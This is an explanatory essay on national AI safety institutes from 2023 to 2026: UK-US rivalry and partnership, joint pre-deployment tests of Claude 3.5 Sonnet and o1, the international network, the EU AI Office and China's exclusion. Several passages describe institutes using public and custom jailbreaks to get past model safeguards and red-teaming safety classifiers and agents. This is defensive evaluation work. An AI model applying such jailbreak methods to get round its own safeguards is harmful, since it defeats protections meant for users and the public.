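# Does competition among national AI safety institutes help or hinder international cooperation?

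## Britain and the United States set up separate institutes, 2023–2024

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without the power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in autumn 2023. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 ten national and EU bodies formed an international network. Both countries renamed their institutes in 2025, and in September 2026 the US government asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute.

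People have argued from the start about whether the world benefits from having several AI safety institutes. Two institutes may duplicate each other's tests, or adopt methods so different that neither can rely on the other's results, and both need early access to models from the same few companies. But a second institute can catch what the first one missed, and each government can support the work with its own legal powers and secret information.

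### What an institute does, and why it needs the companies

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three jobs for the British institute: running evaluations, doing safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give a model a mock computer network and see whether it can break in, or try to trick it into answering a request it should refuse. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body runs these tests before the company releases the model, while there is still time to fix any problems.

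The institute would not regulate, label any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, so it could not force a company to hand over a model. Ministers wrote that its work would depend on access to frontier systems, the most capable models of the day, and that they would seek that access from the companies.

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each agreed to let British officials test models before release, and in June Sunak announced "early or priority access". Nobody had settled what that meant, and British officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which are a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, since other governments, democratic or not, would then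 ask for the weights too.

The two sides settled on much more limited access. The institute would test models on the companies' own servers, the companies would keep no logs of the tests, and the testers would keep classified material out of their questions. A tester who wanted to know whether a model could help with a dangerous virus would ask about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that staff had to protect their relations with the companies in a "purely voluntary regime". The row over weights also bears on the dispute about having several institutes, because a company that expects many governments to ask for access has a reason to give the first one less.

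### Two announcements in one week

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said Britain would establish the "world's first" AI safety institute. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's press release for the institute's launch on 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, called it a "global hub" and described Britain as "in prime position to become the home of AI safety".

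By then the United States had announced an institute too. Two senior members of the Biden administration spoke about it on 1 November. At the US embassy in London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the institute would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models", and said the administration meant its domestic AI policies to "serve as a model for global policy". The official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not mention the British institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at Bletchley itself. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she welcomed the British launch, placed the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, and committed it to "a formal partnership" with Britain's. Sandle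 and Holton, reporting for Reuters, confirmed that she made this commitment in the speech as delivered. A White House fact sheet issued that day, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), also listed information-sharing with the planned UK institute among the US institute's tasks.

Reporters mostly saw the two countries as competing. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, described the American institute as an imitation of the British one. Bloomberg's reporters concluded in *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that Washington did not want to cede leadership to a close ally, and noted that Harris spoke away from the summit to get more press attention. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told them that the US "definitely cut across the summit". They also quoted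 Raimondo telling delegates that "we will compete as nations". Raimondo's prepared text is softer at that point, saying that nations that "compete vigorously" still have to look for global solutions.

Officials on both sides denied any friction. A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had disclosed their plan months earlier and that the two governments had timed the announcement for the summit. Sunak (2023) went further in his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, presenting the two institutes as a decision he had taken "along with Vice President Kamala Harris". Officials had good reason to deny friction after an awkward week, but the documents mostly support their account. Raimondo's prepared text already included the partnership, and the British launch release described it as agreed. The press was also right that there was rivalry, though it was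 largely over credit and attention.

British officials planned to use the summit's second day to persuade other governments to set up their own institutes, according to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023), so being a "hub" did not mean being the only tester. Some of them hoped Britain would be at the centre. The size of the American industry made that hard to sustain, even though the British institute had around ten times the budget of its American counterpart, by TIME's estimate.

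### Would one institute have been better?

The same week, officials raised concerns that institutes would duplicate each other's work by running the same tests and learning nothing more. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, told Sifted that the research body planned under the EU's AI Act would have to cooperate with the British and American institutes to avoid duplication. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitisation, preferred pooled research, along the lines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to a network of institutes. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, complained of everyone working "in silos" and asked for work "together as well as independently". Britain and the United States eventually adopted roughly that arrangement.

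How much a second tester adds depends on how different its tests are. In a hypothetical case, a model has one dangerous flaw, and each of two institutes has a 60% chance of finding it. If their tests are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it 84% of the time. If they run identical tests that succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 60% and the second institute's spending adds nothing. Real tests fall between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, at least one institute would find the flaw 72% of the time.

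By the same calculation, merging the institutes would improve detection only if a single institute with both budgets could find the flaw more than 84% of the time. Sharing findings also matters. If both institutes report to the company but not to each other, the company learns of the flaw 84% of the time, but each government learns of it only 60% of the time.

A different complaint is fragmentation, meaning that the institutes work so differently that nobody can compare their results. Some of this comes from law and politics, and better science won't remove it. Companies disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and so do jurisdictions, including Britain and the United States. The two institutes acknowledged this when they published their first joint results. A safeguard that fails under one country's definition of what a model should refuse may therefore pass under another's.

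Governments also compete for access to new models, including how early they see them and on what terms. Britain was ahead in 2023, but most of the companies developing the models were American, and TIME judged in January 2025 that the US institute might be better placed to secure "unilateral access" if that became necessary.

That imbalance is also one of the better arguments for having an American institute. Britain had little jurisdiction over the leading developers, while the US government could back its requests with law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety test results to the federal government. The governments at Bletchley took the same approach in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the testing session. Each would ensure outside evaluation of frontier models developed within its borders, under its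 own laws. The statement also reserved the right of countries where companies deploy those models to protect their citizens, which gave Britain a role.

National security also favours separate institutes. British ministers argued in the founding paper that only governments can test for some dangers, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. States are reluctant to share such knowledge, and an international body would have to get it from each of them. When the US institute tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped. Separate institutes can also specialise, for example with one building private cyber tests while the other runs public ones, though all these advantages are of limited use unless the institutes talk to each other.

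### The memorandum of April 2024

Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Its terms appear in an official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The two institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model;
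- collaborate on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across the breadth of their work.

The summary states only what the two sides "intend" to do, and for staff exchanges they intended only to "explore" the idea. It contains no deadline, no budget and no way to settle a disagreement. The one promised test was of a model that anyone could already use, so it needed no company's permission. The two sides would share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Because of the condition about contracts, an institute that gets a model under a confidentiality agreement may need the company's consent before it can tell its partner anything.

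Still, the memorandum took effect immediately, and officials promised in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the institutes would work "seamlessly". Two weeks later, Donelan (2024), in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, told Parliament that they were already aligning their scientific approaches. In May the British institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use, and announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the Americans. In UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, also proposed a wider network of institutes to spread the work more efficiently and make testing simpler for companies. The second aim supports one of the critics' points, that dealing with several governments separately burdens a company more than dealing with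 one tester would.

### What the companies had agreed to

When the British institute launched in November 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, each sent a statement welcoming it and looking forward to working with it. The commitments their companies had made at Bletchley were much less clear than this support.

Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' decision to deepen Britain's "privileged access". His government's summary of the summit (UK government, 2023) described an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models. The institute's chair wrote in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing before and after release. But in the statement on the testing session, no company commits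 to giving Britain a model. Companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and most of what follows describes governments' plans. On the day of the session, *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (UKTN, 2023) could not establish whether the deal was binding or voluntary.

In 2024, within months of the Bletchley summit, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* cited Politico's reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give the British institute their models before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. By Sunak's account of Bletchley, the three companies had broken a promise, but the session statement was so vague that it is hard to say what they had broken. A government without legal power probably could not have got a firmer promise.

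Access improved during 2024. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, the British institute tested a near-final version and shared its results with the American institute, according to company documentation quoted in a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The post suggests that the testers may have had only shallow access. Even so, the two institutes had applied their April memorandum to an unreleased model.

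In August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the US institute its own access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were also memorandums without legal force, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The US institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with the British one, and by autumn both were testing the same models at the same time rather than racing for exclusive access.

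### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint exercise covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Before each release, both institutes had access to the model for a limited period and gave the company their findings. The institutes published the findings later, on 19 November and 18 December.

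The testing was only partly joint. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described the institutes' tests as "separate but complementary", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the testing parallel. The institutes agreed on the areas to examine: biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and, for Sonnet only, safeguards. Each ran its own tasks and discussed methods and findings with the other. The US institute relied largely on public problem sets. The British institute wrote many of its own problems, partly because private ones are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

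In most of the cyber tasks, the testers put the model in a virtual environment with standard hacking tools and hid a string of characters, the "flag", somewhere in a target system. The model issued a command, read the result and tried again until it found the flag or ran out of steps. In the o1 exercise, the US institute allowed 100 messages per attempt and ten attempts per task, and counted a task as solved if any attempt worked. The table gives the main scores from the Sonnet overview and its successor, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The best score among the older comparison models is in brackets.

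| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Here, an apprentice is someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In the machine-learning row, the percentages measure improvement, and 100% matches the best human result.

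The cyber rows for o1 show different results on the two institutes' tasks. On the American tasks, o1 beat every comparison model and solved three cryptography problems that none of the others could. On the British tasks, it scored ten points below the best of them. A government with only the American result might have thought o1 was clearly the best of the group at hacking, while one with only the British result would have seen nothing new. This example supports having a second tester, because the two sets of tasks picked up different things.

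The results also cannot be put on one scale, and the samples were small. The gap between 32.5% and 35% in the Sonnet results on the American challenges is one problem out of 40. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported a standard error of eight points for o1's 45% on those challenges, and there were only 13 British tasks at apprentice level. Scores also changed within a single institute. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British apprentice tasks in November and 46% in December, when it served as a comparison model for o1. A change in the number of attempts could produce a gap of that size. On the American challenges, o1 scored about 35% with one attempt and 45% with ten. Much of the difficulty in comparing results therefore arose because the science was new, and a single world institute would have faced it too.

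The two institutes did share some software. The US institute rebuilt its public cyber test to run on agents based on Inspect, the British software. Both institutes also found that Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed, though their methods differed somewhat. The US institute used publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British institute added jailbreaks of its own and got past the safeguards routinely.

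It is less certain how much any of this protected anyone. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release, and expected users with more time to find abilities that the testers had missed. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so its scores may be too low. The British institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property. It also published no biology findings on either model, so outsiders had only the American results in one of the areas where a second opinion would be most useful.

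## An international network forms without China, 2024–2025

By the time Raimondo and Donelan signed the memorandum linking the US and UK institutes, Japan, Singapore and the European Union had also set up testing bodies, and Canada and South Korea soon announced plans for theirs. Ten such bodies would need 45 memorandums to link every pair, so governments began to discuss a single network.

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They also promised to work towards "complementarity and interoperability" in their methods, which in practice would mean that institutes cover different ground but can still use each other's results. They said only that they "may" take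 specific steps, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and writing tests together.

Kenya joined before the first meeting, while Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, took part only through the EU. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States chaired the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST, the United States hoped the Network would prevent a "patchwork of global governance" that could slow innovation.

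### What the ten members agreed to do

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November, covers four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- common good practice in testing, possibly including joint testing exercises and exchanges of national results;
- shared approaches to interpreting tests;
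- information and tools for countries at all levels of development.

In each area the members only "plan" to act, and they qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement does not require any member to test a model or tell the others what it found, and it contains no deadlines or penalties. No company signed it, so members still had to negotiate with each developer for access to unreleased models.

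Governments and private funders pledged some money, but little of it was for testing frontier models. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud. The trade association SIIA listed $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, $7.2 million from South Korea over four years, and additional support from Australia's national science agency, two private foundations and a fund backed by AI companies. The Trump administration largely dismantled USAID a few months later, which put the American contribution in doubt.

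### A coordinating body or a loose club?

Two think tanks published advice before the San Francisco meeting. Both wanted more structure than the members adopted, but for somewhat different reasons.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a Microsoft-funded paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), advised members to start with a few specific projects and a common research agenda. In the medium term, they would develop a shared approach to testing, beginning by agreeing on what terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) cover. CSIS thought it too early to assign fixed roles, since most institutes were only months old. But it suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes do more of the work while newer members contribute in specialised ways. The members that contributed the most staff and money would have the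 most say.

CSIS also wanted the United States to lead. Most frontier developers were American, it argued, so testing practices agreed abroad would mainly affect American companies, and the US government should help write them. This competitive reason for cooperating gave the United States a motive to put resources into the Network, but it also made American support conditional. A government that joins to shape the rules has less reason to stay once it no longer wants such rules or thinks it can set them alone.

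*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focused more on how the Network should be organized. They described it as a gathering of separate entities, with no formal way to admit members or make decisions. British and American officials were doing the work of a secretariat on top of their own jobs. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed core, associate and observer members, and a small secretariat with permanent British and American seats and one to three rotating ones. Working groups would let members cooperate on topics where they had expertise without needing all ten to agree, a requirement that tends to limit projects to the little that every member will accept. They wanted the Network to prioritize standards, information sharing and evaluations.

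However, they did not want companies to give unreleased models to the Network as a whole. Pooled access would let more institutes test the models and would save companies from dealing with each institute separately. But detailed technical information could leak through a member with weak security, and companies wanted to choose whom they dealt with. The Network also had no way to press a company to comply. In the authors' view, developers probably cooperated with London and Washington partly because they had offices there and those governments could pressure them.

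Their argument weakens the complaint that the Network was merely a club, because a secretariat could have organised meetings and circulated results but could not have made a developer hand over a model. Adan and colleagues warned that a company may refuse voluntary testing if it knows that many governments will read the findings. A rule requiring members to share everything might therefore reduce the number of tests they can run.

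Informality also meant that technical staff could begin work without waiting for a treaty, and that institutes with very different legal powers could take part. Members could try out a shared test and drop it if it failed. An informal group avoids some arguments about status, since countries and companies may resent the rank that a formal structure gives them. CSIS also saw that informality could help goodwill, but warned that a group working by consensus can struggle to do anything substantial.

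Critics doubted that such a loose group could achieve its members' aims. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, praised the Network but questioned whether its design matched its ambitions. The Atlantic Council noted that the Network had no mandate to produce global standards and recommended that it advise the organisations that do. That recommendation seems about right for the group the members had created. The Network could help institutes compare methods, which needed little more than staff time and goodwill, but it could not decide who tested which model. It also depended heavily on two members whose commitment might change. In December 2025, the members renamed the Network and Britain became its coordinator.

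### Did the newer institutes specialise?

The British institute was by far the largest, with an annual budget that CSIS put at about £50 million ($65 million). Most members with an established institute had around $10 million. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Canada had pledged C$50 million (about US$36 million), though CSIS found no time period specified for the pledge. Most members' budgets were too small to copy the whole British programme.

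The institutes had nevertheless adopted many of the British institute's functions. CSIS identified nine possible functions from the institutes' public statements, and most members planned to concentrate on the same seven, including research, testing and guidance. CSIS considered this overlap a good basis for cooperation, but it could just as easily lead to duplication if ten small teams each build their own cyber test without enough staff to do it well.

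The table shows how five of the newer members set up their institutes in 2024 and early 2025.

| Country | Host | Early emphasis | Own tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body | Guidance for businesses; evaluation of advanced models | A central aim |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Testing software, including Project Moonshot | Yes, with access from leading developers |
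| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Research; separate state funding for work on synthetic content | Planned; still hiring in late 2024 |
| Canada | Several existing organisations | Research | Planned |
| France | Several existing organisations, including the computing institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE | Evaluation methods | Methods first |

Much of the variation comes from what each country already had. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* contrasted the new British and American institutes with Singapore's, which the government made out of an existing centre. France and Canada spread the work across several organisations. Priorities also differed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), reported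 that France did not mention the risk of advanced AI becoming hard to control when it announced its institute in January 2025. This risk had been a major reason for founding the first institutes.

The newer institutes specialised somewhat, but nobody had divided the work among them. Members also had uneven access to AI models. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, identified Britain, followed by the United States and Singapore, as the members that had secured partnerships with leading AI companies. The others could study publicly available models or rely on what the better-connected institutes chose to share.

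Smaller institutes could still add something by testing what the large ones neglected. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean or Swahili, and a British team could easily miss that, so an inexpensive test in another language can add more than repeating an expensive one in English. Members ran a first multilingual test for the San Francisco meeting, and joint testing exercises became the Network's main practical work.

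### The EU AI Office, a member that can fine companies

The EU's member body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Unlike the other members, it enforces a law. CSIS expected the office's safety unit to have around 50 staff, which would make it larger than most of the institutes. In April 2024 the office agreed to develop evaluation tools with the US institute.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

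These duties under the Act took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so they do not replace the early access that British and American testers got by agreement.

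A regulator, unlike the other members, can legally compel developers to cooperate. It can also use the Network's methods. The Act called for a code of practice setting out developers' duties, and CSIS thought the AI Office might draw on the Network's work in writing it. Everyone would save effort if a company could run one evaluation that satisfied the EU and was also useful to the British and Japanese institutes. CSIS warned of the opposite case, in which ten jurisdictions each ask a company to prove that its product is "safe" by a different measure.

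But a regulator also makes people careful about what they share. Suppose a company lets the British institute test a model before release, and the testers find that the model gives useful help with cyberattacks. The company can fix the problem quietly, but if the institute passes the result to the AI Office, it could lead to an investigation. Adan and colleagues gave members' differing powers as one reason companies might prefer separate agreements with each institute.

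Information may not flow easily in the other direction either. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential material it obtains from developers. The Commission may exchange such material with regulatory authorities in other countries if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but most of the institutes in the Network are not regulators. Members can avoid much of this problem by sharing test methods, software and general lessons while withholding findings about a particular company's unreleased model. This cooperation is useful, but it excludes the results another government would most want to see.

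### Why China was outside

China sent a vice minister to Bletchley and signed the declaration there, in which governments supported an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit, where the company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments. But China did not sign the Seoul Statement, and it was not a member of the Network in November. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the San Francisco meeting as individuals.

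Nobody has fully explained China's absence. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported several theories: China may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded governments, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. American politics also made an invitation difficult. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, used a recorded message to the meeting to warn against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1, so the Network left out a country whose developers were close to the frontier.

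China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues traced it to a group of well-connected Chinese experts who wanted an equivalent of the British and American institutes. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently competed to become the national institute, and forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among them. CnAISDA's eight members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry.

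CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad and advises the government. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, they could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Its leaders said they had government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. The association did not test frontier models itself, but several of its members did, including for risks such as helping a user make dangerous chemicals. The quality of those tests was sometimes hard to judge.

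One reason to admit China is that people in the Network's countries are exposed to any Chinese model that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Another is that the Network cannot claim common testing standards while a leading AI power uses others. Adan and colleagues also expected a wider membership to give the Network more legitimacy. Some of the Chinese experts involved have warned about extreme risks for years. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helped build CnAISDA, has said publicly that humanity could be "eliminated" if it does nothing about AI.

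Opponents worry about what China would learn. Testers often have to get a model's best performance to find out what it can do, and the same techniques can help a developer build a stronger system. Results on cyberattacks or weapons may also reveal a government's own methods and weaknesses. US export controls are another obstacle, because the Beijing Academy is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations. CnAISDA also had little to offer in return in 2025, because it had no tests of its own and no evident authority over Chinese companies.

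Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise in which China could become an associate member, or particular Chinese research institutions could join as observers and work on projects with a fixed end date. This answers most of the security objection, because the Network's members could keep sensitive tests within a smaller group, as they already did. Admitting China to the general work would therefore have exposed fairly little, though the US Congress might still have objected.

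Some contact continued despite China's exclusion. Singapore's officials worked with the Beijing Academy on adversarial testing, and the British institute approached Chinese organisations. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed domestic safety commitments modelled on the ones from Seoul. Rivalry probably helped here, since Chinese experts could point to the British and American institutes when they argued for one at home. But creating a similar institute in China does not by itself give other governments test results from Chinese models.

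### Contact with China in 2026

In July 2026 China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to the China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A commentator in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that this body would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for international work on AI safety. If so, CnAISDA, the partner that the Network's members hesitated over in 2025, may now matter less to them, and its successor may have a much broader political agenda.

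Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a direct US-China dialogue about AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued that the talks would serve the national interest by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not at first say whether it would accept the proposal. Four days after Bessent's proposal, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks. Trump and Xi then ended a summit in Washington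 without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting Reuters, reported that the governments had agreed to set up a communication channel and hold another round of talks in November.

The safety institutes have no settled role in the US–China talks. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the September talks, argued that each government separates expertise from authority. The US institute can test models but cannot control their release, while the Treasury has the president's backing but little experience with AI. China has a similar split between CnAISDA's experts and powerful ministries. The paper recommended technical exchanges between expert bodies under political supervision, starting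 with risks that both governments already recognise, such as the misuse of biology. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next round had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

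## The institutes change their names and keep testing together, 2025–July 2026

The two governments that had done most of the Network's organising changed course within three months of its first meeting. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. That same week Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and the United States did the same in June.

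### New names and new mandates

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a plan for the institute to study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

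The institute's earlier tests mostly support them. Its published work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 covered hacking, software and safeguards, but not bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also left open the possibility that the models themselves could pose a danger, as well as people misusing them.

Critics saw a larger change. Rachovitsa noted that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes. The research group AI Now saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses. But none of this made cooperation harder. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the institute would test models from any country and share its research with allies.

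The American change went further. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among CAISI's tasks. It also included openly competitive tasks, such as assessing rival countries' AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them and tracking "the state of international AI competition". CAISI would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

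MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing, but the work abroad is more consistent with the shift Carvao described.

CAISI's new foreign role fit poorly with the Network, because one member, the EU AI Office, enforces the kind of law that CAISI now had to resist. Lutnick had also made official the motive CSIS had urged in 2024, which was to take part in order to shape the rules. The head of South Korea's institute, quoted by Rachovitsa, responded to the two renamings by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

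### American and British testers keep working together

Any damage to relations between the two institutes should have appeared in their work with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, that work became closer.

The institutes did different work at OpenAI, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. It found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. From May, the British institute attacked the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the company strengthened its defences between rounds. The institutes duplicated almost no work, but they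 also didn't check each other's results.

US CAISI and UK AISI both attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They tested several versions before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one discovery led it to restructure its defences instead of fixing a single vulnerability. It described the two institutes' findings together, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them one institute would have missed.

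The companies and agencies behind these accounts all benefit from a success story. Still, the fixes are specific, and the access was much deeper than what Britain had obtained in 2023. Both companies supplied unreleased prototypes of their defences and versions of their models with safeguards removed. The fear that companies would give each government less once several were asking did not come true for these two governments.

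In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), American officials credited the work to a partnership with the British institute and said it would continue. The two governments also signed a wider technology agreement that September that covered the institutes' partnership. Washington paused the agreement in December over trade disputes.

### How one model gets different scores

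The Network published three joint testing exercises in its first year.

| Published | Led by | US part | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Co-leader | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, general ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Comments on the cyber results | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber skills |
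| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | None | Several, unnamed | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages; cyber skills |

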